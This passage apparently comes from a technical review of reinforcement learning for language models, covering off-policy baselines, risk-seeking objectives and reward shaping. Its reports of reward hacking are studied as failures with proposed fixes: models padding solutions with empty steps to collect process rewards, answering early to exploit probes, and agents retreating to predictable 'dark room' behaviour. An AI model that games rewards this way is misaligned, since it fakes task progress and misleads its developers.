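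The policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability, fell quickly when it was trained only on right answers and stayed close to the original when it was trained only on wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues explain this with the update for a single token. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the model picks the first. If the answer is right, that token's logit rises and the other two fall. If the answer is wrong, its logit falls and the other two rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the second token's logit rises four times as much as the third's. Training on wrong answers therefore moves the model towards alternatives that were already plausible under its own probabilities.

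This describes individual updates, and the two kinds would still balance out in an exact average. The difference in results must come from how real training departs from that average. For example, each update uses a limited sample, and Zhu and colleagues split every batch into several updates, so the later ones used answers from a slightly outdated policy.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and disputed that training on wrong answers alone is enough. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on only right or only wrong answers raised the reward, but less than training on both. On a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training on either kind alone damaged reasoning. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess the final answer without reasoning when trained only on right answers,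 and eventually produced garbled text when trained only on wrong ones. Penalties move probability away from likely tokens without indicating a good replacement, so continued training can make nonsense more likely.

Both studies found that training on right answers lowers entropy, while training on wrong ones maintains it. Tang and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 count new lines of reasoning on 60 competition problems. Between steps 25 and 100, the share of new lines rose from 25 to 38 percent when training used only wrong answers and fell from 18 to 10 percent when it used only right ones. Both studies recommend weighting right answers less than wrong ones, but by different amounts. Zhu and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 for right answers, while Tang and colleagues got their best validation results with 0.5.

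### Learning from an older policy's answers

The advice to emphasize wrong answers can fail when the answers come from another policy, as when training reuses old samples or generation runs in parallel with updates. Write μ for the policy that produced the answers and V for the baseline. The baseline then contributes

−V Σ μ(y) ∇log π(y)

to the average update. This is zero if μ = π, but usually not otherwise. The sum is the update that supervised training on μ's answers would make, so lowering V by δ adds δ times as much imitation of μ. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both describe a lower baseline in this way.

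Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where such training ends. If V is below the average reward of μ, training converges to

π(y) = max( μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ, 0 ) / (average reward of μ − V),

where τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If V equals that average, only the answer with the largest μ(y)(r(y) − V) survives, apart from ties, and it may not be the best one. Above the average, the result depends on where training starts.

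Suppose three answers earn 1, 0.7 and 0, and the older policy gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Its average reward is 0.45.

| Baseline V | Answer worth 1 | Answer worth 0.7 | Answer worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In this example, the best answer disappears once V exceeds one third, well below the threshold. Later rounds sample from the new policy, so they can't bring it back. A very low baseline keeps every answer but improves the policy slowly.

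In their language-model experiments, Arnal and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with rewards of 1 and −1. They refreshed the policy that generated the answers only every 250 steps. With the group's mean as the baseline, all seven runs collapsed. With the mean minus 0.1, training was stable. Raising the baseline above the mean brought on the collapse sooner. (*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives their recommended offset as +0.01, which would put the baseline on the wrong side of the threshold.)

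*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains why repeatedly training on stored wrong answers can break a model. When a policy learns from its own samples, it stops producing a wrong answer that has become unlikely, so the penalties stop too. But a stored wrong answer is reused however unlikely it becomes, and each update lowers its log-probability further. The log-probability has no lower limit, so the logits can grow without bound.

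The lower baseline can reinforce wrong answers. When every answer in the group is wrong, GRPO makes no update, but a baseline 0.1 below the mean gives each answer an advantage of +0.1. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) independently tested Arnal and colleagues' method, which averaged 48.4 percent over seven benchmarks, compared with 46.4 percent for GRPO. The method scored 9 points higher than GRPO on MATH-500 but lower on three harder competitions.

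A lower baseline can therefore reduce diversity when the policy learns from its own samples, because it reinforces whatever the policy happened to try. If the samples come from an older policy, reinforcing them also preserves that policy's variety.

### Curving the success rate

As in the earlier gambles, convex functions of the reward make a policy risk-seeking and concave ones make it risk-averse. Risk-seeking can encourage exploration because it raises the value of approaches that usually fail but occasionally earn a high reward. With 0/1 rewards, however, applying a curve to each reward only shifts and scales it, so the curve must be applied to the average reward to affect risk-seeking.

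The exponential-utility objective does this by averaging e^(br) over responses and then taking the logarithm, where b sets the attitude to risk. A right answer contributes e^b with probability p, and a wrong one contributes e⁰ = 1 with probability 1 − p, so

h(p) = (1/b) log(1 − p + p eᵇ).

Near b = 0 this is roughly p + (b/2) p(1 − p), the average reward plus a multiple of its variance. As b grows, h(p) approaches 1 for any p above 0, since only the best possible result counts. As b becomes very negative, only the worst counts. The corresponding weight is

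h′(p) = (eᵇ − 1) / ( b(1 − p + p eᵇ) ).

Pass@k is simpler. The objective is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and the weight is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

| Objective | Weight at p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain success rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential, b = 2 | 1.95 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Exponential, b = 8 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Pass@8 | 3.83 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 |

At b = 8, the weights are close to 1/(8p), the same shape as those of the log objective in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. Pass@8 gives almost no weight to prompts that the model usually solves.

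These objectives are risk-seeking about the reward of a single answer, but they are concave in the success rate p, so they favour similar success rates across prompts. At b = 2, two prompts that the model solves 50 percent of the time have an average objective of 0.72. One prompt that it always solves and one that it never solves have an average of 0.5, although the mean success rate is also 50 percent.

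### Experiments with risk-seeking objectives

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replaced GRPO's advantage with

Aᵢ = (1/b) ( e^(b rᵢ) / mean(e^(b r)) − 1 ).

When b = 2 and one of 16 answers is right, that answer gets an advantage of 2.14, compared with 0.94 from subtracting the mean alone. When 15 of the 16 are right, each right answer gets only 0.03.

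The first test of the idea used a problem with 100 actions and rewards that weren't limited to 0 and 1. The policy started concentrated on an action worth 0.6, while the best was worth 1. Policies with b below 4 stayed at 0.6, and those with b of 4 or more found the best action. A smaller example shows why the plain update can fail even without sampling noise. Suppose actions worth 1, 0.6 and 0 have probabilities of 1, 80 and 19 percent. The average reward is 0.49, so the second action is better than average. Its logit rises much faster than the best action's because it is so much more common, and the best action's probability falls. At b = 8, the second action has a slightly negative advantage, and the best action's probability rises.

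The table compares GRPO with the risk-seeking version on language models. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@32, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

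The risk-seeking version improved pass@32 by 3 to 5 points without a real loss in pass@1, and the 7-billion-parameter model gave more distinct answers. With higher values of b, the model solved more training problems at least once, but its average reward rose more slowly. Jiang and colleagues recommend b = 2. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, the method beat GRPO but not the untrained model when k was large.

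Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, trained on pass@k directly. Their method rewards every possible set of k answers from a group that contains at least one right answer, and a formula gives the resulting advantages without listing the sets. Entropy fell to a low level in ordinary training, but with pass@k training it stayed high and rose after about 200 steps. Adding a reward for entropy didn't work as well, and at the highest weight tested it made the model collapse.

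On a collection of puzzles, ordinary training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's pass@1 from 4.7 to 12.9 percent, pass@k training raised it to 17.9 percent, and pass@k training followed by ordinary training raised it to 30.8 percent. Adding the pass@k phase helped a 32-billion-parameter model much less, with pass@1 at 45.2 percent after ordinary training alone and 46.8 percent after both phases. On the cryptography puzzles, the larger model reached 96 percent with ordinary training alone, while the smaller model reached 1 percent after ordinary training, 14 percent after pass@k training and 97 percent after both phases. This suggests that pass@k training helps most when ordinary training is stuck.

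One drawback of pass@k training is that it stops updating on a prompt before all the answers are right. With 32 answers and k = 8, the update is zero once 25 are right, because every set of eight then contains a right answer. Jiang and colleagues' objective still gives such prompts a small weight. In their comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it had a higher pass@1 than pass@k training (28.6 versus 26.3 percent) and a slightly lower pass@32 (48.3 versus 49.8 percent).

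### Other causes of lost diversity

Under a 0/1 reward, every mixture of right answers earns the same amount, so the reward doesn't encourage a model to keep several. The mixture it ends up with depends on the path of training. On a single prompt, where p is the probability of a right answer, training on any increasing objective h(p) follows the same average path, but the speed depends on h.

As it trains, the policy loses diversity among its right answers. In a policy with one logit per answer, the average update raises a right answer's logit by an amount proportional to π(y)(1 − p), where π(y) is that answer's probability and p is the total probability of right answers. The more common of two right answers therefore gains more. If they start at 30 and 10 percent, the first answer's logit rises three times as much as the second's.

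| Success rate p | Common right answer | Rare right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 68% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 4% |

These figures hold for the plain success rate, pass@k and exponential utility, as long as the steps are small and the updates exact. Pass@8 can still preserve variety because it almost stops changing the policy once p reaches 0.8, when the rare answer is still at 12 percent. Stopping ordinary training on that prompt at the same point would have the same effect. To show that the curve does more than stop training early, an experiment would have to compare policies with equal success rates on each prompt.

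Finite sampling can also matter more than the shape of the reward curve. Jiang and colleagues tested another method for improving pass@k, by Walder and Karkhanis. Its advantages are always positive, so it reinforced every answer it sampled, as in the example with no baseline. Entropy collapsed quickly, and on the 1.5-billion-parameter model both pass@1 and pass@32 ended below GRPO's.

Clipping is a third possible cause. PPO and GRPO stop rewarding increases in a token's probability once that probability has grown by about 20 percent. In one round, a token at 50 percent can therefore gain about 10 percentage points, while a token at 1 percent can gain only about 0.2. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested clipping with rewards assigned by coin flip and found that it still lowered entropy, so a policy can lose diversity whatever the shape of the reward. The lower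 entropy didn't by itself improve performance.

Jiang and colleagues used the same clipping with the risk-seeking objective and with GRPO, so clipping can't explain why the risk-seeking objective did better. It could still have caused some of the diversity loss in both.

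## Whether potential-based shaping keeps its guarantee in language models

A language model may write thousands of tokens, or take 50 actions in a simulated house, before a program checks the result and returns a single score. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a sound step in a failed solution gets the same penalty as the mistake that caused the failure. If every attempt in a group fails, the group provides no training signal. Developers therefore want rewards for intermediate steps. Potential-based shaping can supply them without changing the best policy, but only if training meets the theorem's conditions. Several recent methods violate at least one of those conditions.

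### What step rewards pay for

A process reward model scores the latest step of a partial solution to a problem. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained such models on automatic labels. For each step of a sample solution, a second model wrote eight continuations, and the step counted as correct if any of them reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing can still count as correct, because the problem is as solvable after it as before.

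Suppose every step scores 0.9 and a right answer adds 5, the weight that Gao and colleagues used. A right answer in 5 steps earns 4.5 + 5 = 9.5, while a wrong answer that repeats easy steps until it has 20 earns 18. Even at 0.12 per step, 42 empty steps earn 5.04, which is more than the 5 added for a right answer.

This happened when the team trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems. Solutions grew longer and broke into many short steps, and some steps were just a single word or an emoji. In one response, the first few steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps that contained only "ready" or "nothing" scored 0.12 and 0.13, and the whole response earned 146.42.

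### Clip and Delta

Clip, one of two fixes that Gao and colleagues proposed, replaces each step's score with min(score − η, 0), where η is a threshold. With η = 0.5, a score of 0.9 becomes 0 and an empty step's score of 0.12 becomes −0.38, so extra steps can never raise the total. Clip can still change which policy is best, because it penalizes a correct solution that needs a step the reward model scores too low.

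Delta gives each step a process reward equal to its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step gets its full score, and the last step gets no process reward because the correctness reward already covers it. The table compares Delta with a potential-based bonus that uses the same scores as potentials, with γ = 1 and a potential of 0 at the prompt and at the end.

| Step | Score | Delta reward | Delta total from this step on | Potential-based reward | Potential-based total from this step on |
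|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| 4 (last) | – | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Both sums telescope. From any step on, the potential-based rewards add up to minus the potential of the state before that step. That potential is already fixed when the model chooses the step, so it can't favour one choice over another. The Delta rewards add up to the score of the step itself, so they favour steps that score well.

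Delta can therefore change which policy is best. Suppose one opening scores 0.95 and leads to a right answer 60 percent of the time, while another scores 0.5 and leads to a right answer 65 percent of the time. With a weight of 5 on correctness, the first earns 0.95 + 3 = 3.95 on average and the second earns 0.5 + 3.25 = 3.75, so the opening with the higher reward is the one that leads to a right answer less often.

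The last step creates a second problem. The final step earns only the correctness reward, but writing another step first adds that step's score, even if it is only 0.12. This gives the model an incentive to delay finishing. Applying Clip before Delta removes the incentive because clipped scores are never positive.

The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set, with the model either always choosing its most probable token (greedy) or sampling.

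| Reward used in PPO | Greedy (%) | Sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Correctness only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Plus raw process scores, after 1 pass | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Plus standardized process scores, after 5 passes | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| Plus Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Plus Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Plus Clip, then Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

The repairs prevented the damage, but the process scores then added little to the correctness reward. Across six models, Clip followed by Delta beat the correctness reward alone by 0.4 to 1.8 points with sampling. With greedy decoding, the largest gain was 0.9 points, and one model lost 0.4.

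### Corrections that keep right answers on top

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two methods to process rewards used alongside a verifiable reward. Both are meant to guarantee that the process rewards don't change which policies are optimal.

The first method, Generalized Reward Matching, subtracts a response's average process score from each step's score. With γ = 1, each response's corrected scores add up to zero, so its total reward equals the verifiable reward. The second method, ADOPS, raises a right response's process total to U, the highest available, if it is lower. It also keeps every wrong response's total below 1 + U. If U is 6, a right answer with a process total of 2 gets 4 extra points and earns 7, including the verifiable reward of 1, while a wrong answer with a process total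 of 6 earns 6.

Forbes and colleagues ran the test on about 84,000 stored responses to 5,750 prompts, with each step labelled 1 or −1. They checked which responses had the highest combined reward for each prompt.

| Process reward | Right answers below the top (% of all responses) | Wrong answers at the top (% of all responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.8 | 3.2 |
| Delta | 0.6 | 13.5 |
| Generalized Reward Matching | 0 | 0 |
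| ADOPS | 0 | 0 |

The first column overstates the danger, since a right answer can rank below another right answer. The second column is more worrying. Delta leaves the first step's score in the total, so if correctness has a weight of 1, a wrong answer with a good first step earns 1 while a right answer with a bad first step earns −1 + 1 = 0. With the weight of 5 used in the original Delta experiments, the right answer would earn 4.

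This test confirms the arithmetic on finished responses, but it involved no training, where the effect of the corrected scores depends on how the algorithm assigns credit. If an algorithm such as GRPO credits every token with the response's total, the corrected scores have no effect, because they sum to zero. If it credits each step only with its own reward and those that follow, the scores no longer cancel, and the guarantee doesn't apply because it covers only the total. Suppose three steps score 1 and the model is about to write a fourth and final step. If the fourth scores 1, the mean is 1 and the step earns 0. If it scores −1, the mean is 0.5 and the step earns −1.5. The first three steps then earn 0.5 each, which offsets the loss in the total, but the fourth step's credit doesn't include those earlier rewards.

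### Potentials in tool use, proofs and length

Other recent work uses potentials without claiming the full guarantee. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images by writing code that crops or enlarges them. The model answers just before the tool call and again after it. Each answer scores 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing, and the reward for the call is the second score minus the first.

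When the two scores were added instead of subtracted, the model could gain reward by writing an answer early, since both probes would copy it. Training reward then rose fastest at first but ended below ordinary GRPO's. Across five benchmarks, the model averaged 72.0 percent with the difference and 67.5 percent with the sum. Feng and colleagues describe the difference as potential-based shaping, but call this a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end guarantee, because GRPO normalizes the signal and the probe only approximates a state's value.

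The proof checker Lean can test each tactic, or step, in a proof. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, gave every tactic in a valid proof a reward of 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error got −0.05 and the rest got −0.1. With 64 attempts per problem, the trained model proved 59.2 percent of the MiniF2F benchmark, compared with 57.9 percent for a model trained with GRPO on the outcome alone. On a second benchmark, ProofNet, both scored 19 percent. Kim and Yun offer a potential-based interpretation of these rewards but say they do not claim a formal guarantee of optimality.

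In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how much text remains in a response. If l tokens remain, the network's target is −(1 − γˡ), which rises towards 0 as the response nears its end. They propose using this prediction as a potential, which would reward progress towards finishing without changing the task. They list the conditions for the guarantee and recommend freezing the network before using it this way, but they did not train a policy with this potential.

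### The theorem's conditions in practice

*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) tested a case in which shaping preserves the best actions. Small Transformers had to identify a hidden target by calling tools that returned noisy evidence, and each call carried a penalty. The task was simple enough that the best policy could be computed exactly. Models trained on the final outcome behaved most like that policy. Models rewarded for immediate progress behaved most like a rule that looks only one step ahead. Models trained with a potential-based process reward stayed close to the best policy.

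Wu and colleagues also varied the factor that sets how much later progress counts towards each step's credit, from none to all. On their test histories, the process reward stopped favouring inferior actions once this factor reached somewhere between 0.90 and 0.95, and the trained models showed the same shift. The experiments used small tasks, handwritten verifiers, and shaping designed to preserve the best actions exactly. Training on real language tasks differs from this setup in several ways.

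The bonus must use the same discount factor γ as the return. Language-model training usually leaves returns undiscounted. If the length potential above used γ = 0.999 while the return used 1, each step would add an extra reward of 0.001 × (1 − γˡ). With accurate predictions, these extra rewards would total 0.37 over 1,000 tokens and 4.0 over 5,000, so a potential meant to reward progress towards finishing would favour long responses. Discounting the task reward at 0.999 would restore the match, but a right answer after 5,000 tokens would then count for less than 1% of its undiscounted value.

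The tool-use reward is the potential after the call minus the potential before it. A complete set of bonuses would also reward the reasoning before the call and subtract the last potential at the end, so that the final potential is zero. Without those terms, an answer that was right before and after the call earns 0, while one that changed from wrong to right earns 2. A policy could therefore gain by holding back a right answer until it had used the tool. Feng and colleagues' training curves show no sign of this, as responses shortened from about 720 to 640 tokens.

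**The potential must stay fixed, or its changes must still let the shaping terms cancel.** A frozen process reward model stays fixed, but a potential computed from the current policy changes with every update. If one version of the potential scores a whole response, the terms still cancel within that response. If an update falls in the middle of a long episode, or training reuses old samples, the algorithm has to subtract the same value that it added earlier, as in Devlin and Kudenko's rule.

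For the guarantee to hold, the potential must depend only on the prompt and the text so far. Kim and Yun build theirs backwards from the end of each proof, a method that works for any sequence of rewards. The same starting state gets a potential of −3 if the proof is valid and has three tactics, but 0.2 if the proof fails with its error at the third tactic, so their potential is not a function of the state.

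**Shaped rewards are not standardized within a group afterwards.** When the other conditions hold, every response to a prompt receives the same total shaping reward, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. But some methods for agents standardize rewards separately at each step, and dividing by each step's standard deviation can stop the shaping terms from cancelling.

Suppose four responses, A to D, take two steps each, with γ = 1. The potential is 0 at the start and the end. After the first step, it is 0.1 for A and B and 0 for C and D. A and C end with correct answers and earn 1, while B and D end with wrong answers and earn 0, so the first steps of A and B were no better than those of C and D. With shaping, the first-step rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second-step rewards are 0.9, −0.1, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.50.

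| Response | Outcome | Sum of both steps, mean subtracted only | Sum of both steps, also divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | +0.5 | +1.90 |
| B | Wrong | −0.5 | −0.10 |
| C | Right | +0.5 | +0.10 |
| D | Wrong | −0.5 | −1.90 |

Subtracting the mean preserves the cancellation. The division then gives the 0.1 bonus at the first step ten times the weight of the matching deduction at the second, so A scores higher than C although both are right. Shrinking the potential to 0.01 makes this worse because the first-step advantages stay at ±1 while the deduction shrinks to almost nothing.

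### The dark room

Philosophers and neuroscientists have long discussed why an agent that tries to avoid surprise doesn't retreat to a dark room, where nothing surprising happens (the "dark room problem"). *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, July 2026) reports that GRPO can produce such an agent.

The main experiments used ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. Success earned 10, failure earned 0 and each invalid action cost 0.1. At every step, the model also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location and which objects it would see. A program checked the prediction and gave it a score Φ between 0 and 1. The added reward was

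0.1 × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁),

so over an episode it could change the return by at most 0.1, a hundredth of the value of success.

Wang notes that the theorem for potential-based shaping doesn't apply here, despite the resemblance, because Φ scores predictions that the policy itself makes. The policy can raise Φ by seeking out places where nothing changes. The last potential also isn't set to zero.

Wang trained three sizes of Qwen3 for 150 updates and tested the final models on 140 games.

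| Model size | GRPO alone, success (%) | With the prediction reward, success (%) | Update at which validation success first reached zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 17.9 | 0.0 | 30 |
| 4 billion | 42.9 | 0.7 | 85 |
| 8 billion | 45.0 | 0.0 | 65 |

The two larger models improved at first, reaching success rates of 34 and 41 percent in validation. Then their accuracy at predicting observations rose to 100 percent, while their success rate fell to zero and they used all 50 steps of each episode.

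The cause is groups where every attempt fails. Their task rewards are equal, so only the prediction rewards and the small penalties for invalid actions vary. Dividing by the standard deviation scales these differences up to a standard deviation of one, as it does with the small formatting and brevity bonuses described earlier. If the prediction rewards vary much more than the penalties, this division cancels the prediction rewards' coefficient λ, normally 0.1. Wang tested λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in every case, and every run collapsed.

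Those advantages are far above the limit of 1.5 for a group of four because the software treated each step as a separate sample and standardized up to 200 steps together, which raises the limit to about 14. Each step was scored only by its own reward, so the score of a step that earned a bonus didn't include the later terms that would have cancelled it. As the policy drifted towards predictable places, it failed more often, and more groups consisted entirely of failures. The added reward vanished once predictions were perfect, but by then there were no successful attempts left to correct the policy.

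Wang then removed parts of this mechanism one at a time in the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Success on 140 games (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 42.9 |
| Prediction reward | 0.7 |
| Prediction reward, groups with only failures dropped | 40.7 |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.9 |
| No prediction reward, no division | 57.9 |

Removing the division prevented the collapse even though the potential still violated the theorem's other conditions. This is strong evidence that the division caused the collapse. The last two rows suggest that the prediction reward provided no benefit in the first place, though each figure comes from one run and has a margin of error of about 8 points. Removing the division after the collapse didn't help. Reducing λ gradually to zero helped only if the reduction finished during the early period of improvement.

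The failure recurred on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The prediction reward cut success from 60.4 to 1.0 percent, and removing the division by the group's standard deviation brought it back to 59.4 percent. On ALFWorld, PPO and two other methods that don't use this division didn't collapse, but a method that groups individual steps and keeps the division collapsed. These comparisons used one run each, and all the models came from the Qwen3 family.

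Training on the same predictions through a separate supervised loss, without a reward, raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success to an average of 59.5 percent over three runs. But targets made of random words raised it at least as much, so the gain didn't come from learning to predict the environment. On the 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs with the correct targets collapsed to zero success.

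Wang concludes from these results that, under group standardization, a step reward is dangerous if it keeps varying within groups while it, rather than task success, accounts for most of the spread. It is more dangerous if the policy can control it. Random rewards with the same variance as the prediction reward slowed learning badly but never produced the dark room.

The rule explained every collapse in the reward experiments, but it also wrongly predicted one for a reward for recalling earlier observations, which left success at the baseline level. Success fell to 32.1 percent with a reward for progress in prediction accuracy. That reward had seemed safe because progress should stop once the model predicts well, but accuracy levelled off below its maximum and the reward kept varying. Wang therefore advises developers to measure whether a reward's variance fades instead of assuming that it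 will, and to subtract the group's mean without dividing if they add step rewards at all.
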